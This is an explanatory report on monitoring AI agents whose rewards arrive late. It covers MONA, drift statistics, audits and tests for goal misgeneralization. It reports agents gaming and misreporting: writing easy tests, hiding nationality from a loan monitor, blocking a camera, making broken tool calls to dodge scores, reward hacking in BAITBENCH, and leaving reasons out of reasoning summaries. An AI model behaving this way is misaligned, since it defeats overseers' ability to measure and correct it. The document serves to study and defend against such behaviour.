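An agent may also learn to use its influence to improve its score, as in this variant of an example from Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each further point of forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75% is stable, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 83%. That is too high, since heads then comes up only 77% of the time, but the expected error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. A trainer who gives the forecaster full credit for its effects would therefore encourage it to exaggerate.

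*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed early on that the choice of training method can bring out such behaviour even when the reward stays the same. In its experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate, which lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The agent's objective was to maximise only the current reward, so it should never cooperate, and simple learners mostly didn't. But when an outer loop trained many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, sacrificing current reward to improve their future situation.

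In a simulated news service, the same outer loop made recommendations more accurate and also changed readers' interests faster and further. To counter this, the team rotated agents among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's investment went to the next agent. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

These were small artificial environments, but the mechanism could easily arise in a business. A seller might reward its agent for individual orders and then, each quarter, keep whichever version made the most money. This selection adds a long-term incentive that the reward doesn't contain.

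Later work found related behaviour in language models. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, cites 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues in which models went from flattering users to subtler tampering with their rewards. In ordinary product training, Cursor's Composer influenced its own measurement by learning to make broken tool calls to avoid bad scores.

### Optimising each step for an overseer's foresight

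One proposed remedy is to stop rewarding an agent's earlier steps for what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, set out a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA chooses the action in each situation $s$ to maximise

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

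where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer predicts the consequences but doesn't wait to see them. The agent can still learn a long plan if each step looks sensible to the overseer, but it gains nothing from an early step whose only purpose is to make a later cheat possible.

The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its measured reward rose while its code did badly on better tests the team had withheld. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

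The second setting was a simulated loan decision. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

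In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training led it to block the camera and push in two boxes. Using the released results of one version, Heath reports that this happened 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

Those approval scores came from a known good policy, which a real overseer won't have. Heath replaced them with a learned model's predictions. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so too little training probably explains most of the failure.

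MONA removes the wait for a reward, but its protection depends on keeping actual results out of the overseer's judgement. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan case and used the result as approval, the hidden signals came back. A seller that updated its overseer using the defaults that followed the agent's offers could reintroduce the same incentive, only more slowly. But an overseer that is never updated will keep approving lenient terms during an attack, because its foresight comes from calm conditions.

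Under MONA, the agent also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant, so an overseer would have been very unlikely to approve it beforehand. In 2025 the team thought that existing systems probably didn't need MONA and recommended more monitoring first. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single action, such as setting a due date just after the seller's waiting window closes, so the overseer would have to spot that.

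### The case for rewarding long-run outcomes

Supporters of long-run outcome rewards can reply that an overseer's approval is also a proxy, and one that is easier to game. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, training on judgements made after seeing simulated consequences produced a more honest assistant than training on immediate judgements. An agent rewarded for a quarter's profit could also learn from experience that lenient terms attract fraud, whereas a MONA agent would learn this only if its overseer already understood the fraudsters.

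Another objection is that training an agent on single steps doesn't guarantee that it thinks in single steps. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's warning in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) that a model may learn to pursue goals through its own reasoning. They accept that MONA removes only the training incentive to cheat over several steps. They respond to Liang and colleagues' result by arguing that hindsight helps against flattery, which takes a single step, but rewards plans that corrupt the later evaluation.

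The two sets of experiments are consistent because Liang and colleagues' assistant couldn't change the simulated consequences, while the models in the MONA experiments could influence how the team scored their later work. Long-run outcomes are therefore a safer reward when the agent has little control over how the company measures them. The seller's agent can't easily alter bank records of repayment, but it can alter due dates and decide which orders to refuse. The seller could fix the due dates itself, reward the agent for repayment on individual orders, and leave the overall share of lenient terms to staff who have seen the results of the randomised changes. This would give up any better overall policy the agent might have found without these restrictions.

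## Watching for failure while outcomes are pending

If an attack begins on day 100, the seller makes 60,000 more offers before the first completed outcome from the attack arrives. This wait is a *blind period*, when a deployed system acts without outcomes that show how well it is doing. Staff can still watch the incoming orders, their scores from a risk model and any complaints. They can also pay to investigate some orders early.

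Solozobov sorts the available measures into seven kinds, each with its own weakness.

| What to watch | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's scores | A new mix of cases | Worse outcomes among cases with the same scores |
| Inputs, such as order size or account age | A new mix of cases, even if scores hardly move | Worse outcomes among cases that look the same |
| The model's uncertainty | Unfamiliar cases | Confident mistakes |
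| Disagreement between several models | Cases where the decision is unstable | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Complaints, staff overrides and review rates | Harm that has already reached people | Recent harm; staffing and policy changes also move these numbers |
| Outcomes that arrive early | Worse outcomes from any cause | Failures that now take longer to surface |
| Substitute labels, such as card-network alerts | Rough performance without a wait | Attacks designed to avoid the substitute |

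The first four need no outcomes, so they give results quickly, although running several models is expensive. Fraudsters can also avoid disturbing these four more easily than the others.

### The population stability index

Lenders most often measure drift with the *population stability index* (PSI). It compares the share of cases in each score band now, $p_i$, with the share when the lender built the model, $q_i$:

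$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose a risk model sorts the seller's lenient orders into safe, middling and risky bands. In calm conditions the bands hold 50%, 30% and 20% of orders and default at 1%, 5% and 15%, which gives the usual 5% overall. The shares then move to 40%, 30% and 30%:

$$(-0.1)\ln 0.8 + 0 + (0.1)\ln 1.5 = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063.$$

By custom, lenders treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, so this change would raise no alarm. Yet defaults may have doubled. If fraudsters have learned to resemble the safest customers, and the safe band now defaults at 10%, the overall rate is

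$$0.4 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 15\% = 10\%.$$

Solozobov notes that the 0.2 threshold has no known error rate. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) warn in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that the obvious alternative, a significance test, works badly on the large samples lenders have. With three bands and 1,000 orders, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.002, so a test would flag a PSI of 0.063 within a day. With 60,000 orders, the same test would also flag a move from 50/30/20 to 49/30/21, which raises the default rate by only 0.14 percentage points if each band defaults at the same rate as before.

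Other drift tests compare the same two distributions differently. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, for instance, is the largest gap between the cumulative shares, here 10 percentage points. None of these tests can distinguish a real change in customers from a change in how the lender measures them. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new credit provider checks everyone's record for marketing purposes. Every customer now has one more credit enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. The tests can also miss a real change, because inflation can reduce borrowers' ability to pay before any recorded feature moves.

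### Why some drift leaves no trace

The new shares of 40/30/30 fit very different default rates, depending on what caused them.

| What has changed | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Only the mix of orders; each band defaults as before | 6.4% |
| Fraudsters now resemble safe customers | 10% |
| Only the base rate; defaulters and payers each look as they did before | 29% |

The last figure comes from the calm period, when 60% of defaulters and 17.9% of payers fell in the risky band. If $\pi$ is the new default rate, then $0.6\pi + 0.179(1-\pi) = 0.30$, so $\pi$ is about 29%. The other two bands are also consistent with that rate. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses the same assumption to estimate, without new outcomes, how far off a model's probabilities are. These estimates are wrong if the assumption fails, as it does when fraudsters change how they appear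 in the data.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Any procedure that approves orders automatically using inputs, scores and the outcomes that have arrived will approve the same orders in two worlds where these data are identical. But every approved order still pending could be paid in one world and default in the other, making the procedure's current error rate 0% in the first and 100% in the second. The procedure therefore can't guarantee any useful limit on current risk unless someone first limits how far pending outcomes may differ from past ones.

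Solozobov, an independent researcher, illustrates the problem with 590,540 public e-commerce transactions. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then tracked three kinds of label-free measure over the next five 30-day windows. The combined measure moved away from its normal course in all five windows when Solozobov added noise to the inputs, and again when both inputs and labels changed. When Solozobov relabelled more and more frauds as genuine and left the inputs alone, it detected nothing in any window. That result was certain in advance because the measures don't use labels, so it demonstrates the theorem rather than testing it.

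The same paper simulates blind periods of 30 to 180 days and scores how well the available evidence supports a decision. Even without drift, the score falls below the paper's minimum of 0.5 after about 32 days. With concept drift, it falls to 0.24 by day 60, compared with 0.42 without drift. Solozobov chose the weights and decay rates, so a seller shouldn't treat 32 days as a measured limit.

### Estimating performance from the model's own probabilities

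*Confidence-based performance estimation* uses a model's predicted probabilities in place of the missing outcomes. If the model gives order $i$ a default probability $\hat p_i$ and flags the risky band for extra checks, its estimated recall is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{flagged}} \hat p_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} \hat p_i}.$$

In calm conditions this is 3.0/5.0, or 60%. After the shift to 40/30/30 it rises to 4.5/6.4, or 70%, so the model appears to have improved. But if the safe band now defaults at 10%, the true figure has fallen to 4.5/10, or 45%.

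The calculation works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 15% of the orders it scores at 15% default. Concept drift breaks calibration, and Solozobov says the estimates then usually overstate the model's performance. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) proposes checking calibration directly with a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up deviations over time so that small persistent ones eventually trigger an alarm. The chart also estimates when the problem began, but it needs outcomes, so the seller would be checking forecasts that are already 60 days old.

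Prati and de Faria combine the two sources. Their method counts each known case with its real outcome and each pending case with a calibrated probability $\tilde p_i$, and replaces the probability when the outcome arrives. With $f_i = 1$ for flagged cases and weights $w_i$ that favour recent ones, estimated recall becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{known}} w_i f_i y_i + \sum_{\text{pending}} w_i f_i \tilde p_i}{\sum_{\text{known}} w_i y_i + \sum_{\text{pending}} w_i \tilde p_i}.$$

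The error in this estimate depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are. In one test by Prati and de Faria on 284,807 card transactions, transactions that the model flagged as fraud had only a 10% chance of ever receiving a label. The model's true F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.012. Using the model's raw scores in place of missing labels gave an estimate of 0.95, because all the missing labels belonged to flagged transactions. After the researchers recalibrated the scores on the labels that had arrived, the estimate fell to 0.011.

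Delay made the correction less reliable. In 15 runs with late labels on the same data, estimated recall was still about 14 percentage points too low, and estimated F1 was about two-thirds too low. In a simulation where every label eventually arrived but labels for positive cases took longer, recall calculated from the known outcomes alone was nearly right, while the corrected estimate was 5.5 percentage points too high.

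The correction is useful only if outcomes arrive while their cases still count in the measure. If a seller's outcomes take 60 days to arrive and its dashboard covers the last 30 days, none of the cases on the dashboard have completed outcomes. Apart from defaults that surface early, every figure on it comes from the model's predictions.

### A new base rate or a worse model

When late outcomes arrive, the seller has to interpret them. Prati and de Faria simulated a fixed classifier while the share of positive cases fell from 50% to 5%. F1 dropped from 0.85 to 0.36, but recall and specificity changed by less than 0.01.

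Their detector therefore tracks recall and specificity. It updates recall only when a confirmed positive arrives, and specificity only when a confirmed negative arrives. They used simulation to set the alarm threshold so that a whole run with no change has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A shift in base rates then added no false alarms on average. With thresholds set the same way, a detector that averaged both measures over calendar time had 6.4 percentage points more false alarms after such a shift.

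The detector found a 20-point drop in specificity in 86% of simulated runs, but an equal drop in recall in only 53%. Detecting a drop in recall requires positive cases, which may be rare. The detector found the drop 19% of the time with about 25 positive cases after the change, and 85% of the time with about 250. On real electricity and airline records in their original order, it raised false alarms in most runs, apparently because those records already contained real drift.

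Knowing which kind of drift has occurred can prevent unnecessary retraining. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) compared retraining after every alarm with retraining only when the relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed, which is called concept drift. In two simulations of concept drift, retraining raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% and from 60.4% to 86.2%. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

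Oda also measured how late labels affect such a monitor. The monitor detected concept drift after 1,300 cases with immediate labels, 2,300 with labels 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 with labels 2,000 cases late. It still detected changes in the inputs on time.

### Predicting the first model's mistakes

PRODEM, a method Sethi and colleagues developed at Mastercard, uses a second model to predict when a fraud model will be wrong. The fraud model has to be fast and easy to explain because it scores live payments, but the second model can be larger and slower. The team trained the fraud model on two months of data, then trained the second model to recognise the fraud model's mistakes in the third month.

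For each new transaction, the second model estimates the chance that it was misclassified. A flagged transaction that was probably misclassified counts as a false positive, and an unflagged one counts as a missed fraud. The system raises an alert if the estimated share of fraud detected, measured by value, falls below 75% of its starting level, or if estimated false positives rise above 125% of their starting level.

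The team tested this for six months on card transactions and on accounts. PRODEM raised its alert in month 4 on both data sets, while two drift tests and two measures of the fraud model's confidence raised theirs in month 5 or 6. The table compares PRODEM's estimates with the real changes between the first month and the sixth.

| Measure | Actual change | PRODEM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions: share of fraud value detected | −55.6% | −34.1% |
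| Transactions: false positives | +201% | +170% |
| Accounts: share of fraud value detected | −32.4% | −51.3% |
| Accounts: false positives | +173% | +144% |

The losses show how much a model can deteriorate within a typical blind period. The evidence for PRODEM's early warning is weaker. The data are proprietary, and the one-month lead on each of two data sets may partly reflect where the team set each method's threshold. The test also didn't account for late labels. The second model was trained on data from month 3 and put into use the next month, although the paper says that labels take one to six months. The formula for the share of fraud value detected also divides by the true total of fraud, which nobody would know yet.

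Deng's proof applies to PRODEM too. Both models calculate their outputs from the inputs, so PRODEM can warn of failure only if the inputs change as well. A second model trained on calm orders would not predict more errors in the safe band.

### Checking every day

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that a team that checks calibration every day at the usual 5% significance level will almost certainly get false alarms within a year. If the checks were independent, 18 false alarms would be typical. The paper's method limits the chance of raising even one false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

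A running likelihood ratio can provide such a guarantee. Twenty days after the order, 1.67% of the seller's lenient orders show a default in calm conditions, compared with 4% during an attack. The ratio starts at 1. Each order with a visible default multiplies it by 2.4, and each order without one multiplies it by 0.976. While conditions stay calm, the ratio's expected value remains 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. During an attack, it reaches 100 after about 385 orders on average.

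Months of calm orders would push the ratio close to zero, and an attack would then take far too long to raise it again. The seller can start a new ratio every day, but must then divide its allowance for false alarms among 365 tests. To keep the yearly chance of any false alarm at 1%, the seller has to wait until a ratio reaches 36,500 before raising an alarm, which takes about 880 lenient orders.

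That standard is too high for a response as cheap as tightening terms. Tighter terms cost 200 a day if the alarm is false and save 6,200 a day if it is true, so they are worth imposing whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 3%. If attacks start about once a year, a ratio of 12 is enough to reach that chance, and about 200 orders during an attack will usually produce that ratio. The seller should keep the higher standard for responses that are expensive or hard to reverse.

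### Paying for outcomes early

The seller can shorten the blind period by investigating some orders immediately. Suppose an audit costs 5, takes two days and reliably identifies fraud. In calm conditions, 1% of lenient orders are fraudulent and another 4% default for honest reasons, while during an attack 8% are fraudulent. If staff audit 50 random lenient orders a day and raise an alarm when they find at least 5 frauds in a batch of 100, they would catch an attack in the first batch about 90% of the time. About one calm batch in 300 would trigger a false alarm.

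With this alarm the seller could tighten terms around day 104, after losing about 25,000. Waiting for the defaults visible at day 20 would cost 124,000. The audits cost 91,000 a year, so they pay for themselves if attacks happen at least about once a year. Audits can catch fraud early because it is already present when the order comes in. An audit on day 2 can't identify an honest customer who will lose a job on day 40, so a lender worried about a recession gains much less from audits.

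Even random audits grow old, and Deng adds an allowance for their age. Let $U$ be an upper confidence limit on the error rate found by audits, $\bar g$ their average age, $L$ the fastest daily rise in errors that the company considers possible, and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable error rate. The company may automate a group of decisions only if

$$U + L\,\bar g \le \alpha.$$

Deng applied the rule to public data with simulated audits. In one case, 6,643 audits averaging 15 days old had found 85 frauds among automatic approvals, a rate of 1.28%. The upper limit was 1.91%, just under the permitted 2%, so with $L$ set to zero the rule allowed automatic approval. Of the 2,777 transactions it approved that day, 1.48% were fraudulent. If the company had allowed for a rise of even 0.01 percentage points a day, the rule would have sent at least some of those transactions to staff.

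The choice of $L$ matters a great deal, and it can't be determined from old data. In a stress test with unsafe conditions, the rule wrongly permitted automation in up to 4% of cases when $L$ was correct, up to 61% when it was half the true value, and almost always when it was zero. More auditing isn't always better, because audits use the same staff as ordinary reviews. On the e-commerce data, staff had to review 27.0% of transactions at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at 10%, and 37.6% at 30%.

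Random audits are best for measuring how often the agent fails, but other cases may teach it more. Active learning usually requests labels for the cases a model is least certain about. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022) point out in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* that when these labels arrive late, the model stays uncertain about similar cases in the meantime and keeps requesting labels for them. Until a requested label arrives, their method estimates it from nearby labelled cases, giving more weight to recent ones. It was consistently more accurate than the previous best approach with the same number of labels.

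Castellani and colleagues also change the labelling budget after an alarm. They quadruple it for the first seventh of a set period and halve it for the rest, so the total stays the same. For the seller, this means 200 audits a day for ten days and then 25 a day for sixty. The change improved accuracy considerably, but the alarms were based on changes in the inputs, which the experimenters had deliberately corrupted. The seller could base the alarm on the results of random audits instead, and keep at least 25 audits a day random throughout.

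### When the agent shapes its own inputs

An agent chooses part of what it reads. If an update leads it to check fewer addresses, a drift test on the text it reads will raise an alarm even if customers haven't changed. The agent's mistakes can also look like outside change. In Bansal and colleagues' wholesale simulation, the agent's stock shortages looked like weak demand.

The seller should therefore run its drift tests on details recorded before the agent's first action. It should also keep a frozen earlier version of the agent and run it on the same orders without sending its offers. If the frozen version's decisions change from one month to the next, the orders have changed. If the two versions decide differently on the same orders, the updates caused the difference. This comparison is less useful for long tasks, where a different first step would have led to different replies. Testing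 an agent that manages stock for a quarter requires a live comparison or a simulator.

An agent's own confidence is a poor measure of how likely its work is to fail. If staff release whichever version reports the fewest likely failures, they will select for reassuring reports as well as for good work. Using a separately trained model to estimate failures avoids this, as long as its estimates never enter the agent's reward.

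Some measures of an agent's behaviour don't depend on outcomes. Cursor, for example, discovered from the editing rate that its model was avoiding risky edits. The seller can likewise count refusals, unusual due dates and orders that will never receive a score. If any of these counts rises suddenly after an update, the seller has reason to investigate immediately, because the agent could be hiding its failures in these ways.

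### When to slow, freeze or roll back

Slower updates limit how much the agent's behavior can change before its results arrive. Each 10-point increase in the share of lenient terms would cost the seller another 620 a day during an attack, or 37,200 over the blind period. A frozen agent stops learning but keeps making offers, so freezing it during an attack saves nothing unless the seller also switches to strict terms. Rolling back to the previous version helps only if an update caused the problem. If the world has changed, the previous version probably also learned from outcomes that predate the change.

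The thresholds below are starting points for the seller.

| Measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Order details recorded before the agent acts | PSI above 0.02 in a day | Slow: halve the size of updates and audit more orders |
| Share of lenient terms | 10 points above the latest version with complete outcomes | Freeze until newer outcomes arrive |
| Audits or early defaults missing from the data | Three days | Freeze |
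| Random audits | 5 frauds in 100 orders | Switch to strict terms and freeze |
| Defaults visible at day 20 | Attack 12 times as likely as calm | Switch to strict terms and freeze |
| Refusals, unusual due dates and unscored orders | 2 points above the frozen version on the same orders | Roll back |
| Completed profit, compared with the frozen version on randomly chosen customers | Two standard errors lower | Roll back |

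With three score bands, chance alone would push the daily PSI above 0.02 about once in 60 years. Weekends and holidays will push it above that threshold much more often, so the seller should compare each day with similar days and test the threshold on last year's orders. The profit comparison detects only large failures. If the frozen version handles 50 real orders a day, 60 days of trade will reveal a loss of about 0.8 per order, which is four times the difference between lenient and strict terms in calm periods.

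Copying thresholds from another business is risky. Deng decided in advance that an assumed rise of 10% of the risk limit per period should send every decision back to staff. That happened on three data sets, but on a fourth the rule still automated 99.2% of decisions.

The seller should also decide in advance when to loosen its terms again, and should require stronger evidence for loosening them than for tightening them. It could keep lenient terms for 50 random customers a day, at a cost of about 310 a day while the attack lasts. After 40 days, 1,000 of these orders will be at least 20 days old. About 17 of them will have defaulted if conditions are calm again, compared with 40 if the attack continues. A group this small attracts few fraudsters, so even after a good result the seller should raise the share of customers on lenient terms in steps, and wait for the early defaults after each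 step.

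## Testing what the agent has learned

Good results show that an agent's rule has worked so far, but several rules could have led to the same late rewards. The agent's decisions under those rules may differ only after conditions change, and the seller would then wait 60 days to see the effect. A test can reveal those differences beforehand.

### Two rules with the same record

Suppose the agent also decides which orders to approve. Each day brings 800 orders from accounts more than a year old, of which 3% default, and 200 from newer accounts, of which 15% default. An order breaks even at a 10% risk of default, so the old accounts earn 7 per order and the new ones lose 5. The seller wants the agent to approve orders with a risk below 10%. An agent that has instead learned to approve orders from old accounts makes the same decisions, and either rule earns 5,600 a day.

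Criminals then start hijacking old accounts. They place 100 extra orders a day, using devices and delivery addresses new to the accounts, and never pay. An agent that looks for likely repayers refuses these orders and still earns 5,600. An agent that approves old accounts loses 9,000 a day on the fraudulent orders, or 540,000 before the first outcomes arrive.

The seller can tell these rules apart without outcomes. It can take 100 stored orders from old accounts, replace the device and address with unfamiliar ones, and count how many the agent approves. If the agent approves nearly all of them, it is relying on account age. If it refuses them, it may still have learned a wrong rule, such as "approve familiar devices", which would also turn away a loyal customer with a new phone. To catch that, the seller also needs test orders with a new device but the usual address.

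### Goal misgeneralization

An agent that kept approving the hijacked accounts would be showing *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. In one, an agent learned a video game in which it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

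The team names two prerequisites: training must be varied enough to teach real skills, and some other goal must match the intended one during training but not afterwards. Such a goal can easily arise when late outcomes all come from a single regime, because anything that held throughout the regime can stand in for the intended goal.

In another of the team's games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was valuable. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. A seller's agent could learn to overvalue first instalments in the same way.

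*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes examples in which the agent's situation changes over time. One agent gained points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters hit it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include some time without monsters, fixed the problem.

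Another of their agents never stopped learning, like an agent that a business keeps updating while it is in use. It chopped trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As its skill improved, it usually cut down the whole forest. It then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some trees standing.

More data of the same kind wouldn't have prevented these failures. If the training cases fit two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this problem formally.

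### Wrong goals, exploited scores and lost skills

*Reward hacking* can look like goal misgeneralization, but it begins with a faulty score. The agent scores well in training by a means the trainer didn't intend, such as setting a due date just after the waiting window closes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also distinguishes misspecified goals from misgeneralized ones. A trainer can stop reward hacking by correcting the score, but goal misgeneralization calls for more varied training cases.

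*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading language-model agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. The agents hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs, and a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid, so confusion about the task can't explain those runs.

Some shortcuts are harder to spot. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find rules such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models just listed the answer for each train, and a weak checker accepted the list. The team then renamed the trains and cars, because a real rule would still work but a list would not. They also trained two identical models, one with the weak checker and one with a checker that used renamed tasks. The gap between scores on the original and renamed tasks kept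 growing for the first model and stayed near zero for the second. A seller can similarly replace the customer names and account numbers in stored orders. If the agent's decisions change, it has probably memorized who repaid.

An agent may also lose skill. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the requests, tools and responses that tool-using agents dealt with. Performance fell by varying amounts, whether the agents had learned from examples or by reinforcement learning.

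*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also measures how well the agent achieves the suspected wrong goal, to distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill. An agent that approves nearly all old accounts and refuses nearly all new ones is competently applying the wrong rule, while one that approves orders at random or can no longer look up the account has lost skill. Shah and colleagues suggest another check, based on their provisional definition of capability. If brief extra training is enough for the agent to do the intended task well, it already had the skill.

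### Five rules that late rewards could teach

The seller's rewards fit at least five rules, including the intended one.

| What the agent may have learned | When it earns as much as the intended rule | Test | Result that suggests this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the terms that earn most now (intended) | Always | All the tests below | Offers follow the real chance of repayment |
| Offer what suited an earlier regime | Until the regime changes | Same orders, with evidence of the opposite regime | Terms stay the same |
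| Get the first instalment paid | While the instalment predicts repayment | Offer a way to secure the instalment that doesn't help repayment | The agent uses it |
| Move losses past day 60 | While no available terms delay losses that long | Say that scoring now continues to day 90 | Due dates move past day 90 |
| Avoid actions that get a score | While every action gets a score | Mix easy and hard tasks with known answers | Unscored results cluster on the hard tasks |

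The regime test is fair only if the agent sees some evidence of the regime, such as a count of recent early defaults. If fraudulent orders look like other orders and the agent has no such count, even a perfect agent would offer the same terms in both regimes.

The window test distinguishes two habits that have the same bad result. If an agent offers 75-day due dates only because they scored well, it will probably keep offering them when the seller announces a longer scoring window. An agent that aims past the end of scoring will move its due dates again, so training with a longer window would correct only the first habit.

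*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses the same idea to find models that pursue whatever the grader rewards. Such a model behaves as intended as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The experiment therefore trained models on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave them tasks where earning the reward conflicted with what users or developers wanted. In one task, a late version of OpenAI's o3 could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. It broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty.

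People also avoid work that could hurt their scores. *Using a National Representative Sample* (Qiu, Freundlich et al., 2019) cites evidence that New York surgeons turned away high-risk patients after the state published each surgeon's death rate. Cursor's Composer did something similar with its broken tool calls. To detect this habit, the seller should check whether the agent refuses good orders that are hard to assess.

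### A quarter in SMB Bench

Bansal and colleagues built their wholesale simulator, SMB Bench, to test whether agents notice late consequences and act on them. Each morning the agent starts a new conversation, receives its own notes, the business's records and the day's supplier quotes, and orders 18 to 20 perishable products. It can choose to protect its restaurant customers from short deliveries, and the simulator then fills any gap with local produce at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

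The team ran six businesses under three conditions. Short deliveries don't reduce later orders in normal quarters, but they do in customer-loss quarters. In supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The agent sees the same information on the first morning in all three conditions, so it can only learn which one it is in from what happens next.

Sixteen models completed 859 scored runs. Only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon ($7,703) and Claude Fable 5.2 beat the fixed buying rule on average.

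| Buyer | Normal quarters | Changed quarters | All 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $907 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |

An agent's performance in normal quarters is a poor predictor of its performance after a change. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $650 less than the fixed rule in normal quarters but $7,932 less in changed ones. A more complex scripted buyer averaged $10,795 using only information the agents also had, so the tasks were not impossibly hard.

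Many agents identified a problem without acting on it. For nine of the models, the team examined 323 quarters in which short deliveries reduced later orders. The agent wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the drop in 21.4% of these quarters, but it both wrote this and protected all its customers within three days in only 3.7%. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs and never acted on it in time. In 136 cases, an agent had written down a demand forecast for a product, and in 79% of these it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount.

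An agent's explanations are therefore weak evidence of the rule it follows. The summaries of reasoning that companies provide may be even weaker. In 91 cases, two OpenAI models wrote a reason for holding back an order in their notebooks, but the reason never appeared in the summaries. The team could read the full reasoning of DeepSeek's model, and the reason appeared there in 43 of 45 cases.

### Training from saved mornings

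Bansal and colleagues first trained the agent on a daily proxy, a score for each morning's decision about restocking onions. Training raised the score, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the gains didn't carry over to other businesses. Large orders for one product affect all the others, because products share delivery fees and cash. The reward was at fault, since the agent had learned what the trainers rewarded.

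Copying successful agents didn't work either. The team trained an open model on 65,235 actions from 44 profitable runs. It became much better at predicting those actions, but 17 of its 24 test runs ended early because of errors such as malformed tool calls, and none beat the run it started from.

The team then trained Qwen3.8-27B, another open model, from saved states:

1. Pick a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an earlier run by a leading model.
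2. Replay all the previous days exactly, so that stock, cash, customers and notes are as they were.
3. Have the new agent continue from there to day 89, four times.
4. Give a continuation a reward of 1 if it finishes properly and earns more than the original run did, and 0 otherwise.

With $\bar R$ for the average reward of the four, the advantage is essentially

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\bar R}.$$

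A single success among four attempts gets +3 and each failure gets −1. Every continuation has the same past and faces the same random events, so differences in profit come from the agent's own choices.

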